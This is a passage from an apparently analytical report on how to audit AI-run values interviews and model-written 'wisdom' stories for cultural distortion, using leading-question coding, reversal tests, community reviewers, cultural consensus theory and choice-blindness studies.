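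Lack of space is a poor reason to use a misleading label. Nine categories can't cover every motive, but "financial security for oneself or one's family" is only a few words longer than "financial independence".

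## Testing the model's questions and its stories about wiser values

All the checks so far take the source record as given, but the model's questions helped to produce it. Participants also vote on which value is wiser after reading a story that the model wrote, so the story may affect their votes. To find out how much the model influenced the answers and the votes, a project has to vary the questions and the stories.

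### What the interview questions presume

The Moral Graph chatbot has four ways of getting from an opinion to a value. They suit people who think of values as guides for making choices, but work less well when somebody cites a rule, an elder or a scripture.

The chatbot usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, which presumes there is a choice. A Muslim who fasts during Ramadan may decide when to get up for the meal before dawn, but not whether to fast. If the chatbot asks what he pays attention to, he may well talk about the meal and never mention the obligation to fast.

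Asking for the good thing behind a rule assumes that the rule is a means to something else. Edelman and Klingefjord write that the chatbot usually finds a "more universal value that many would agree with". Some of the agreement they found between Republicans and Democrats could therefore arise because the question moves everyone towards more general values.

The chatbot asks for a personal story on the assumption that people's experience is a good guide to what they value. But someone who cites scripture may see their experience as something scripture should correct. When the chatbot asked the Christian participant in the American trial for a story, she answered with a commandment. It asked again, and she described her pregnancy scare. Its next questions were about that episode, in which she would, by her own account, have broken the rule she was defending.

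The chatbot comes closest to including elders when it asks about role models. But it asks what an admired person would pay attention to, which treats the elder as an example of good judgement to copy. The Hindi-speaking mother may want the boy's grandfather to speak to him because of his place in the family, whatever she thinks of his judgement.

These presumptions suggest which participants an audit should look at most closely. None of this shows that the questions did harm, and a good human interviewer would also ask why.

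### The defaults in models' advice

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) provides some evidence about which way a model might lean. Jeripity Venkata had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash give advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts represented users from ten countries, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the country. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from these scores a score for each country's values, based on the World Values Survey.

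On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey score, by 0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes in the training data. Advice on whether to challenge a manager was also slightly more deferential than the survey scores.

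The survey scores are the weak part of this audit, so the gaps between them and the advice don't reliably measure how far the advice departs from local values. For four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's score is 5, the top of the scale, so the advice could only match it or look more collectivist. India's score on women's careers is 1, the bottom of the scale, so the advice could only match it or look more individualist. The question numbers also don't match their labels. In that wave of the survey, Q71, which the audit uses for attitudes to authority, is about confidence in the government, and Q75, which it uses for women's careers, is about confidence in universities.

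The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the survey. When no country was named, replies averaged 4.23 for the American prompts, between 3.90 and 4.17 for eight of the other countries, and 3.15 for the Hindi prompts. The models therefore gave individualist advice almost everywhere and fairly balanced advice in Hindi. These scores also need some caution, because the judges knew which country each user came from and most of the dilemmas have a narrator who already leans towards the individualist option ("I do not want to give up my career"). A reply that merely supported such a narrator would score as individualist.

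Advising also differs from interviewing, and a model that tells people to follow their hearts might still ask neutral questions if instructed to. The audit is a reason to test interviewers for an individualist lean, but it doesn't show that they have one. It also suggests the test has to cover each language and model. With the country named in both cases, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist.

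### A statement written before the interview

The simplest check is to ask participants, before the model asks anything, to answer a fixed question in their own language about what matters to them and why. The project stores this statement as the first part of the source record. A coder can then mark whether each claim on the card first appeared in the statement, in a later answer or in one of the model's questions. If the mother's statement mentions *izzat* and the grandfather, but her later answers are all about motivation, the auditor can see that her focus shifted during the interview.

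The American trial collected something close to this, because participants answered a fixed opening question before the chatbot wrote any of its own. Klingefjord and colleagues used these first messages to rate how ideological people sounded. An auditor could also use them to measure how much each group's answers changed afterwards.

Some of that movement would be real reflection, and a short statement always leaves things out. Writing the statement may also make people defend it later. A project can test for this by having a random half of participants skip the statement and checking whether their interviews differ from the other half's.

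### Randomly assigning the interviewer

To separate steering from reflection, a project can randomly assign participants to different interviewers. Chance makes the groups roughly alike, so a consistent difference in their answers must come from the interviewer. For each cultural group, the auditor calculates

influence = average score with the model − average score with a human

Suppose the score is the share of a person's reasons that cite duties to others, and that Indians average 0.70 with a human and 0.50 with the model, while Americans average 0.35 and 0.33. The influence is then −0.20 for Indians and −0.02 for Americans. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, reliably detecting this 0.18 difference in influence takes about 90 people in each of the four cells, or roughly 350 interviews.

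The human interviewers should come from the participants' own communities, but this doesn't make their interviews the correct ones. A woman might tell a chatbot that she doesn't care about her family's *izzat*, and never admit it to someone who could know her aunt. The experiment shows that the interviewer matters, but people have to read the transcripts to work out why.

The same method works for languages. A project can randomly assign bilingual participants to interviews in Hindi or English. People may answer differently in their two languages whoever is asking, so using both human and model interviewers in each language would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

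In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 university students by text, in English, about asking for academic help. They randomly assigned half of the students to a trained but non-expert human interviewer and the others to a small language model, which wrote follow-ups to questions the researchers had set.

The interviews took about the same time (a median of 28 to 29 minutes), but the model asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers asked 14. Students wrote 65% more in total for the model. Coders rated the answers as equally relevant, at 4.9 out of 5. Answers to the humans scored 3.8 for specificity and answers to the model scored 3.6, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7.

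These results are useful, but a student who gave a long, detailed, on-topic answer to a leading question would score well on every measure. Both kinds of interviewer were told to avoid leading questions, but Guven and colleagues didn't measure whether they followed that instruction. Asking twice as many questions also gives a model twice as many chances to steer the participant. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped at least one question, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. A values project should count skips by cultural group, because a skipped question may be one that made no sense to the participant.

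Software for a proper steering test already exists. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform behind this line of work. The platform can ask the main questions exactly as the researchers wrote them and randomly assign people to versions that differ in wording or order.

Comparing several model interviewers is cheaper than hiring human ones. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) used five AI interviewers on the same three topics with a total of 450 participants. However, all five ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so if that model has a bias that persists whatever its instructions, the five could agree because they share it. A steering test should include models from different companies.

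Favourable ratings from participants can't replace these experiments, because a friendly interviewer that attributes views to people that they didn't express could get the same ratings. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 66 people in Brazil after short interviews with a customised version of ChatGPT, and found that 90.9% felt comfortable and 95.5% thought the questions were clear. But the survey left out anyone who gave up partway. The researchers also received summaries written by the model instead of full transcripts, and they say they didn't test whether the summaries were faithful.

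### The order of the questions

Anthropic's interviewer asked people first for a positive vision of AI, then for ways that AI could go against it. Anthropic acknowledges that this structure may have led people to dwell on the positive and on tensions between their hopes and fears. But it argues that any such effect should be about equally strong for every tension, whereas people who mentioned a benefit were between 1.6 and 3.0 times as likely to mention the matching harm, depending on the tension.

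That is a fair argument that the structure didn't create the whole pattern. But it doesn't show how much the order raised the share of people with a positive view of AI (67%), or whether the effect was larger in some countries. Someone who thinks it rude to criticise a host's product may find it especially hard to turn negative after describing their hopes to Claude.

Asking a random half of participants about their concerns first would have taken almost no extra effort. With about 5,000 respondents in South Asia, comparing the two halves could have detected a shift of around four percentage points there. The same approach would work for the follow-up question about what people's productivity was for.

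### Coding leading questions

Where a project has only transcripts, coders can examine the model's questions directly. They should see what the participant had said up to that point, but not the reply, so that they don't judge a question by its result. They could mark a question that

- invites a "yes" to wording the model supplied;
- names a motive the participant hasn't mentioned;
- asks again after the participant has already answered;
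- passes over a rule or an authority to ask for something more personal.

In the Christian participant's transcript, the chatbot's last two messages before the card contained four yes-or-no questions, all of which invited a yes. It asked, for example, whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and whether it helped her feel more aligned with her values. She answered that it did both, in nearly the same words the chatbot had used.

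She didn't accept everything, though. When the chatbot asked whether attending to her feelings and to the outcomes of her actions opened up new possibilities, she replied that it would if she remembered to look to the Bible. People don't always follow leading questions, so counting these questions measures the pressure on each group but not how much their answers changed.

At least one coder should belong to the participant's community, because an outsider could easily miss that a question is insulting or presumptuous. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 interviewers tried out follow-up questions from GPT-4o and gave their opinions. Some worried that a model would use culturally inappropriate language, but a minority thought that, with guidelines, a model might make fewer mistakes than people.

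Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes an interview process that double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds". This is the right risk to check for, but if the interviewing model does the checking, it is evaluating its own output, so outside coders are still necessary.

### Telling the story in both directions

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the prompts for the transition stories to distinguish a gain in wisdom from a change of interests. As a result, each story presented one value as wiser before anybody voted.

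In the story that moves from discipline to curiosity, the narrator's eyes light up, an image from the curiosity card. The opposite story is easy to write. The narrator follows their curiosity into astronomy, chess and Italian, and gives up each one when it gets difficult. Then they start practising the piano for 20 minutes every evening, and a year later they can play a piece they love. Many readers would probably agree that this person became wiser too.

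A reversal test uses this symmetry. For each pair of values, a project writes one story about a person moving from A to B and another about a person moving from B to A, with similar length, detail and emotional force. Each participant reads one of the two, assigned at random, and says whether the person in it became wiser. If 70% say yes to the first story and 15% to the second, people seem to consider B wiser. If the second story instead gets 65%, the votes largely reflect how the stories are written.

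Because the two groups are random samples of the same population, the second result implies that at least

0.70 + 0.65 − 1 = 35%

of people would call both changes a gain. Some might have a good reason, since a rigid person may need curiosity and a scattered one may need discipline. But an arrow in the moral graph means that the wiser value makes the other unnecessary in that context. Votes for both directions don't support an arrow either way.

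Neither report on the American trial describes a reversal test. Edelman and Klingefjord report discarding only two of 71 potential edges because voters disagreed about the direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a persuasive story would also produce it. Klingefjord and his co-authors admit that the story step is "susceptible to model bias" and say more work is needed on how far "participants can be swayed one way or another by a convincing story".

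The test also matters for Edelman and Klingefjord's hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add values to the graph for people to check. One of their conditions is that the AI can't produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. That condition fails if current models can already write convincing stories for both directions of a transition.

Model-written text can shift opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Reading a short story is different from writing with an assistant, so the study doesn't show how much a story would affect a wisdom vote.

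The American trial was too small to test every edge. Its 500 participants each judged three stories, which gives at most 1,500 votes, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 edges. Splitting these between two directions would leave seven or eight each. With a trial of that size, researchers could still pool about 750 votes for the original stories and 750 for the reversed ones, and estimate the average difference to within roughly five percentage points. They could then reserve the full test for the edges that determine which values rank highest.

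Future projects could also use real stories from participants' chats, as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest. The model would then no longer invent the stories, but a real person's account of changing their mind can be just as one-sided, so the project would still need stories from people who changed their minds in the opposite direction.

An auditor can start checking the stories for cultural distortion before anyone votes, by counting which value the model made the wiser one in each pair. If it chose the more individualist value in 80 of 100 pairs, the graph could lean individualist even if the stories swayed Indians and Americans equally. To check whether the model's choices are unusual, the auditor could ask people from several communities to choose the wiser value in the same pairs without reading any stories.

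## Review by native speakers and by members of the community

A Hindi speaker who compared the mother's two sentences with "Nurturing self-motivation" would probably notice within a minute that the family's *izzat* had been left out. This is the simplest check, and most of the checks so far already rely on people from the participants' communities as coders, sorters or interviewers. But a project that asks for "somebody from India" could get a translator, a sociologist or a village elder, who would not be equally good at every task.

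### Language, knowledge and standing

A reviewer may speak the participant's language well, know her culture, or have standing to speak for her community. Project teams often assume that anyone with one of these qualifications has the others.

Annotators can know a language without knowing the community that speaks it. Someone who has studied Spanish for eight years can spot a mistranslated verb but may not know what a Bolivian grandmother expects of her godson. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of how well language models handle culture-related tasks, had 15 volunteer annotators, 11 of them native speakers. The other four were Chinese nationals who had studied Korean, Spanish, English or Japanese for between eight and 20 years. Non-native volunteers were supposed to have spent more than five years in the language community, but the table of their backgrounds lists one year of residence for the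 Japanese-language annotator and none for the Korean- and Spanish-language ones.

Native speakers can have the same problem. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Portuguese is the central language in many immigrant homes in Luxembourg. A translator from Lisbon could read every word of an interview from one of these homes and know very little about the life it describes. An emigrant who left Lucknow 40 years ago may still speak perfect Hindi but know more about how families there dealt with homework in 1986 than about how they do now.

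A person can also know a community well without speaking its language. An anthropologist who has worked for years in a Hindi-speaking village through an interpreter may know who admonishes a boy there and why. But she couldn't check a card written in Hindi, and nobody in the village would accept her as its representative.

Standing is a matter of authority, so a person can have it without the other two. Suppose an Indigenous community elects a lawyer to its council. She grew up in a distant city, speaks only English and is still learning the customs. She can agree to a project on the community's behalf, but she can't tell whether a card misuses a word from the community's language. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include Indigenous peoples' authority to control data about them. A reviewer can check whether one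 person's card matches what she said without that authority, but a project needs it before publishing a merged card as "what this community values", however accurate the card is.

It makes sense to ask native speakers and community members different questions. A native speaker can check whether a translation weakened a duty or lost a condition. A community member can explain what the words imply to people there and what the participant probably left unsaid, such as her reason for choosing the grandfather. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a survey of 51 multilingual benchmarks, makes a similar distinction by recording separately whether native speakers helped annotate each data set and whether the data set is grounded in the local culture.

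### Running the review

The reviewer should see the participant's own words beside the card and, like the coders, shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the card. If a record has one card written by a person and one by a model, the reviewer should see both in random order.

The form should list the kinds of distortion so that the auditor can compare reviewers' answers. A reviewer with one record and one card can find omissions, near equivalents, softened stances and duties recast as choices. They need the whole interview to judge steering, and the other people's cards to judge merging.

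Auditors can borrow wording from existing rubrics. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three independent reviewers per language rated 100 translated survey questions from 1 to 5. Two of their four criteria were whether participants would respond to the translation in the same way as to the English, and whether culturally loaded terms had the most appropriate equivalent. An auditor who sees a score of 2 knows that something is wrong with a card but not what, so a values review should record the kind of distortion as well as its severity.

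Reviewers also need space for comments. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), native speakers rechecked a well-known benchmark's translations into Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani. They graded errors as critical, major or minor, and could add comments or write their own translation. A reviewer who replaces "a trusted person" with "his father's father" gives the auditor a precise report of the error. Comments can also show that the list of kinds of distortion is incomplete. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and domain experts jointly create the categories for judging health chatbots. A values project could likewise let its reviewers add kinds of distortion.

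*Languages Still Left Behind* used only one person per language, which makes it hard to tell an error from a matter of taste. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) had three native speakers independently judge whether each of 500 test questions, 100 in each of five languages, depended on cultural knowledge. It measured reliability using their original answers, from before a GPT-assisted consistency review. An auditor should also keep the original answers, because a model asked to resolve disagreements might well remove the minority's view.

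Discussion can still help, as in team translation, if it comes after the independent judgments. In *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026), outside reviewers challenged doubtful answers, and the annotators either revised or justified them. The annotators were also told to answer some questions from lived experience, without AI or a search engine, which seems a good rule for any community reviewer. By contrast, in *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of factual questions, the team met once or twice a day to align everyone's interpretation of the guidelines. Such meetings are a good way to produce consistent questions, but if reviewers agree after them, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

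### STELA

The review closest to a check of values cards is in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study. It held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants discussed sample chatbot conversations that touched on stereotypes and other harmful speech. Two researchers then did by hand what a values elicitation pipeline has a model do. They separately turned the participants' comments into rules, compared the results, and merged similar rules from different groups into a final set of 38. For example, when a participant complained that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the rule became that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user.

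Four outside experts, one for each group, then checked whether the rules were clear and faithful to what the participants had said. The researchers had kept the relevant quotations and showed them to the experts, who compared the rules with people's own words. But with only one expert per group, agreement between experts can't be measured, and the main paper doesn't report how many rules they changed. It describes the experts' experience with qualitative research and identity-based harms, but not whether they belonged to the communities. The communities are also very broad, as Bergman and her colleagues acknowledge. For example, "Southeast Asian" would include both a Filipino nurse and a Hmong farmer.

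The researchers kept a second review, on legal standards, safety and human rights, out of the ruleset they analysed, so readers can see what participants wanted before anybody corrected it. Other values projects should also keep such a review separate, because a reviewer who thinks a value is bad may otherwise report that the card is wrong.

The resulting rules differed from those of AI companies. About 21% of the labels the researchers gave to the community rules were for impartiality, compared with none of those given to the rules behind Claude and Llama 2. Some of this difference may come from the sample conversations, which the researchers chose for their relevance to these groups.

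### Singapore's red-teaming exercise

In late 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, organised a review across many more languages. In this red-teaming exercise, reviewers tried to make models give replies that contained stereotypes. It is therefore better evidence about how reviewers behave than about values cards.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a test of four models by 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries. The specialists questioned the models in English and in a regional language, and flagged replies they considered biased. Annotators then reviewed each flag and accepted 49.2% of the 829 English flags and 67.2% of the 1,380 regional-language flags.

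IMDA takes the difference as a sign that models' safeguards are weaker outside English, though it warns about confounding factors. An important one is that staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English replies, while an annotator appointed for each country graded the regional-language ones. A Singaporean could easily reject a flag about people from Jeolla, a region of South Korea, that a Korean would accept. Part of the 18-point gap may therefore reflect how well the annotators knew the cultures. Having the same local annotators grade both sets would have separated the two explanations.

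With one annotator per country, it is also impossible to tell whether a difference is between the countries or just between two people. Acceptance rates varied a lot by country and language, which IMDA takes as a sign that people had their own ideas of what counts as bias. The annotators struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" in borderline cases, and IMDA thinks several annotators for each regional language would have helped.

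Some of these cases required knowledge beyond a good command of the language. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and somebody flagged this as lacking regional inclusivity. IMDA points out that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. In another case, the Thai team gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about an old chicken and a mother snakehead fish, and the model repeated it. People often use the idiom for somebody clever or experienced. A reviewer who had learned Thai from textbooks might have missed the error.

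A follow-up with 308 online participants produced another 3,104 flags, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a new round with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but that round tested for data leaks, so there is no second set of results on cultural bias to compare with the first.

### Weighing reviewers by their agreement

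A simple majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much influence as a careful one. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) developed a method for estimating, without an answer key, how much each person knows. The approach, now known as cultural consensus theory, assumes that tennis players will agree with each other about tennis more than people who have never played, because the players know the answers and the others are guessing.

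The theory assumes that every question has one right answer in the community and that people answer independently. Each person has a competence, D, which is the probability that they know the answer to any given question. If they don't know, they guess. On a yes-or-no question, two reviewers always match when both know the answer, and match half the time otherwise. So their rate of agreement, M, is

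M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to

2M − 1 = D₁D₂

Suppose Asha, Bilal and Chitra each judge the same cards as faithful or distorted:

| Pair | Agreement (M) | Product of competences (2M − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asha and Bilal | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Asha and Chitra | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Bilal and Chitra | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the two products that include Asha and dividing by the one that doesn't gives her competence squared, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Bilal's is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and Chitra's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6. With more reviewers there are more equations than unknowns, and software finds the values that fit best.

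These competences determine how much each vote should count. Including lucky guesses, Asha is right 95% of the time, Bilal 90% and Chitra 80%, which are odds of 19, 9 and 4 to 1. Suppose both verdicts were equally likely beforehand. If Asha calls a card faithful and the other two call it distorted, the odds that it is distorted are 9 × 4 = 36 to 19, or about 65%. If Chitra's competence were only 0.2, her odds would fall to 1.5 to 1, and the card would more likely be faithful, at odds of 19 to 13.5.

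Romney and his colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. The competence scores they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the scores they calculated from the real answers. The method recovered the right answer to every question except one, about the star of the film *Spartacus*, on which most of the students shared a false belief. In a values audit, reviewers who all misread an old-fashioned word the same way would look equally knowledgeable.

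The method needs more people than most reviews use. Settling 95% of the questions with 99% confidence takes at least nine reviewers if their average competence is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5.

It also assumes that people who don't know the answer are equally likely to guess yes or no, which is a serious problem when most cards are fine. Suppose two reviewers tick "faithful" on a random 90% of cards without reading them. They will agree 82% of the time, so 2M − 1 is 0.64 and each appears to have a competence of 0.8. To avoid this bias, Romney and colleagues suggest replacing matches with covariance, which measures whether two people's answers vary together. For these two reviewers it would be about zero. The auditor could also expose them by including enough seeded distortions, which are planted changes of meaning for which the auditor knows the right answer.

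### The reviewer who disagrees

Assuming one right answer causes a deeper problem when members of a community disagree. Suppose nine of ten reviewers think a card is distorted if it omits a mention of *izzat*. The tenth, a young woman who grew up hearing the word used to keep girls at home, often thinks such a card conveys what the participant meant. All ten are equally careful, each with a competence of 0.9 judged by their own view, but her view calls for the opposite verdict from the others' on 30% of the cards.

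Her corrected agreement with each of the others is 0.81 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.324. Dividing by 0.9 gives her a competence of 0.36. The method treats her as mostly guessing and gives her vote about a quarter of the weight of anyone else's. If she differed from them on more than half of the cards, her competence would be negative, which the theory doesn't allow.

Romney and colleagues say the theory applies to shared beliefs, not personal preferences, and they provide a test of whether people share a culture. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. One underlying pattern accounted for 69% of the variation in how much they agreed, and the next for only 8%, as the theory predicts when people share a culture. When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether each needed hot or cold medicines, the two largest patterns accounted for 23% and 20%. The researchers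 concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

This test would not detect the young woman, because the theory can account for a single dissenter's answers by treating her as a poor reviewer. Two dissenters would be easier to detect, because their corrected agreement with each other would be 0.81, while competences of 0.36 predict only about 0.13. An auditor should therefore recruit several reviewers from every part of a community that might see things differently. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a later version of the theory that allows more than one set of right answers, but finding them still requires enough people on each side.

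Some evidence also counts against treating competence as a fixed trait. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, applied the method to food avoidances among 450 people in the Ituri Forest in the Congo. A person's score could change significantly depending on who else was in the group. The high scorers were also not the people with more schooling, higher intelligence or a recognised role as keepers of traditional knowledge. Aunger selected subsamples and recoded answers in ways that users of the method normally don't, and his referees objected, so his results may make the method look less stable than it usually is. But a score that depends on the rest of the panel is a poor reason to discount somebody's judgment about values.

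The method is better suited to questions that have one answer in the community, such as whether *dada* can mean the mother's father or whether "a little difficult" is a refusal. It can also help identify reviewers who aren't paying attention. For disputed judgments about a card, it seems better to publish how the reviewers split and their reasons than to weight the votes.

### Elites, reputations and unusual participants

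People who can review cards in English often differ from the people interviewed. All the annotators for *Languages Still Left Behind* had higher education in English and worked or studied at a university. A professor in Delhi may share the Hindi-speaking mother's nationality, religion and language and still find her concern about the neighbours embarrassing or quaint. IMDA also warns that a small group of experts may not represent the diversity within a country.

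Dropping the requirement for English would solve part of the problem. If the project has a good Hindi version of the card, a reviewer who speaks only Hindi can compare it with the mother's words, and a bilingual reviewer can separately check the Hindi card against the English one. The project could then recruit reviewers from the other participants, who are at least as ordinary as she is. It should also report verdicts by the reviewers' age, sex, class and region. Even an elite reviewer can find plain omissions, since the professor would see that *izzat* is missing whatever he thinks of it.

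Reviewers may also protect their community's image. Suppose a father says he would never let his daughter marry outside their caste, and the card describes him as someone who values "a shared background". A reviewer who knows that foreigners will read the card might approve it. That would hide what the father said, even if the reviewer has good reasons to worry, as some STELA participants did, about chatbots dwelling on the negative side of minority cultures.

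Asking reviewers to point to the words that support each verdict makes it harder for them to protect their community's reputation unnoticed. An auditor can also measure this bias by planting some distortions that make participants look better to outsiders and some that make them look worse. If reviewers catch 80% of the unflattering changes and 40% of the flattering ones, they are probably protecting the community's reputation. Native speakers from outside the community have less reason to do this, which is a reason to have both groups review the same cards.

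The most important objection for individual participants is that reviewers may impose a norm on them, and so introduce the stereotyping that the review is meant to detect. For example, if an Indian mother doesn't care about *izzat*, a community reviewer might mark her faithful card as distorted because no mother he knows would say that.

Some review questions make this mistake more likely. Plum and colleagues propose having a model describe a culture's norms, asking people who know the culture to mark each description as true or not true, and deriving short value statements from those marked true. Annotators would then judge whether each statement is true for the culture, how important the value is there, and whether the statement is too vague or too narrow. The proposal has no results yet. Its questions suit claims about groups, such as "people in this region value financial independence",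 so they could help check merged cards and summaries. They are the wrong questions for one woman's card, because it can describe her values accurately even if almost nobody around her shares them.

For an individual's card, reviewers should keep to what that person meant. Some risk of distortion remains, because community reviewers are there to fill in what her words leave unsaid, and they can only do so from what people like her usually mean. A sensible precaution is to have them mark whether each verdict rests on her words or on local custom. Her words should decide when they contradict custom, and the project should ask her, if it still can, about anything reviewers can only infer from custom.

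## What participants' approval of a rewritten value shows

If the Hindi-speaking mother reads "Nurturing self-motivation" and says that it expresses what she cares about, it seems presumptuous for an auditor, or even for a reviewer from her own town, to call the card distorted. A statement like hers is an endorsement, and the argument for relying on it goes roughly like this:

1. People are the best authority on their own values.
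2. The participant read the card and could change it.
3. She approved it.
4. So the card is faithful.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that she would have noticed an unfaithful card and objected to it.

The argument is strongest if we accept that the card differs from what she typed. People can often recognise a good description that they couldn't have produced, as when a friend supplies the word you were looking for. Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants finished the process with a better idea of what was important to them. On this view, the source record is a first draft and the card improves on it. If fidelity means matching what she meant, only she can directly compare both texts with that meaning.

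### The approval figures from the American trial

All participants in the American trial could edit their cards. In the survey afterward, 89.1% felt well represented, which the researchers defined as answering 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A participant who thinks the card is right except for one important condition could easily give it a 4. The Christian participant, who accepted her card only for fellow Christians, might well have done so. One survey question also combined two things by asking whether "the values you submitted and voted for" expressed what the participant cared about. Someone who disliked her own card but liked the values she had voted for could reasonably say yes.

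A high approval rate can mean that the card is accurate, that it is too vague to object to, that the interview persuaded the participant, or that the participant is being polite after a friendly 15-minute chat. Because cards were merged, most participants were judging one that the model had drafted from somebody else's interview. When 95% of people say that a merged card represents them well, either the matching is very accurate or people readily accept a card written about a stranger.

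For comparison, the researchers also ran two consultations on Pol.is, with 300 Americans in each, and their own process scored higher on every relevant survey question. This makes it less likely that the high ratings only reflect a habit among online survey-takers of rating things highly. But participants may have preferred a conversation about their lives to voting on strangers' comments. The comparison also didn't include a second, less faithful set of cards, so it can't show whether people would have approved those as readily.

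The paper describes a second figure, 89%, in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. In an appendix, 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These claims are different, because a participant could think their value's position was fair and still prefer it to the winning value.

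Finally, approval did not vary with how ideological a participant's first answer was. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a good sign, because ideological participants might have felt that the process was trying to convert them. But turning a slogan into a card presumably takes more rewriting than turning a personal story into one, and if approval stays the same however much the model rewrites, it may not measure fidelity at all.

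### Noticing a reversed opinion

People sometimes fail to notice when someone shows them the opposite of what they chose, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden paper slip then replaced two of the statements with their opposites but left the ratings unchanged. The experimenter asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them.

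Participants corrected only 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed opinions on current issues, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original views.

One of the reversals closely resembles a change a values elicitation pipeline might make. It replaced the statement that being moral means following society's rules with one that it means weighing the consequences of one's actions. Participants caught this change about as often as the others. They caught more reversals when they held strong views, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31% of them.

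Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the original opinions weren't real. They suggest that people may be more flexible about hard moral questions than they seem. Even if they are right, the argument from endorsement still fails. If somebody would sincerely defend either of two opposite cards, her approval of one is genuine but doesn't show that it represents her better than the other.

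Participants in a values interview should be more likely to notice a change than the people in Hall's experiment. The chatbot asks them directly whether the card is right, while Hall's experimenter asked people to explain an answer they had no reason to doubt. They have also just described their lives in detail, so they have more to compare the card with than a mark on a scale. But the omission of a grandfather from the card is much easier to overlook than a complete reversal of an answer, which is about as large a change as anyone could make.

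People may also notice a change and say nothing. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI replies, and 200 times the next page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice. They objected to only 9% of these swaps, which isn't very surprising, since the texts were unfamiliar and had nothing to do with their own values. Yet 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them could describe the trick at the end of the study but had never objected.

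### Approving a model's version of one's own opinion

The best recent evidence is about people's own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

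Participants edited only 23% of the models' paragraphs, and mostly lightly. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They read a text about their own views, could change it, and approved it, which is exactly what the argument from endorsement describes.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues left out the cases in which writers preferred their own version. In the rest, the model's version made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. The researchers also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, and the impressions were less accurate for the models' paragraphs. This suggests that the models weren't just correcting clumsy paragraphs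 that undersold strong opinions.

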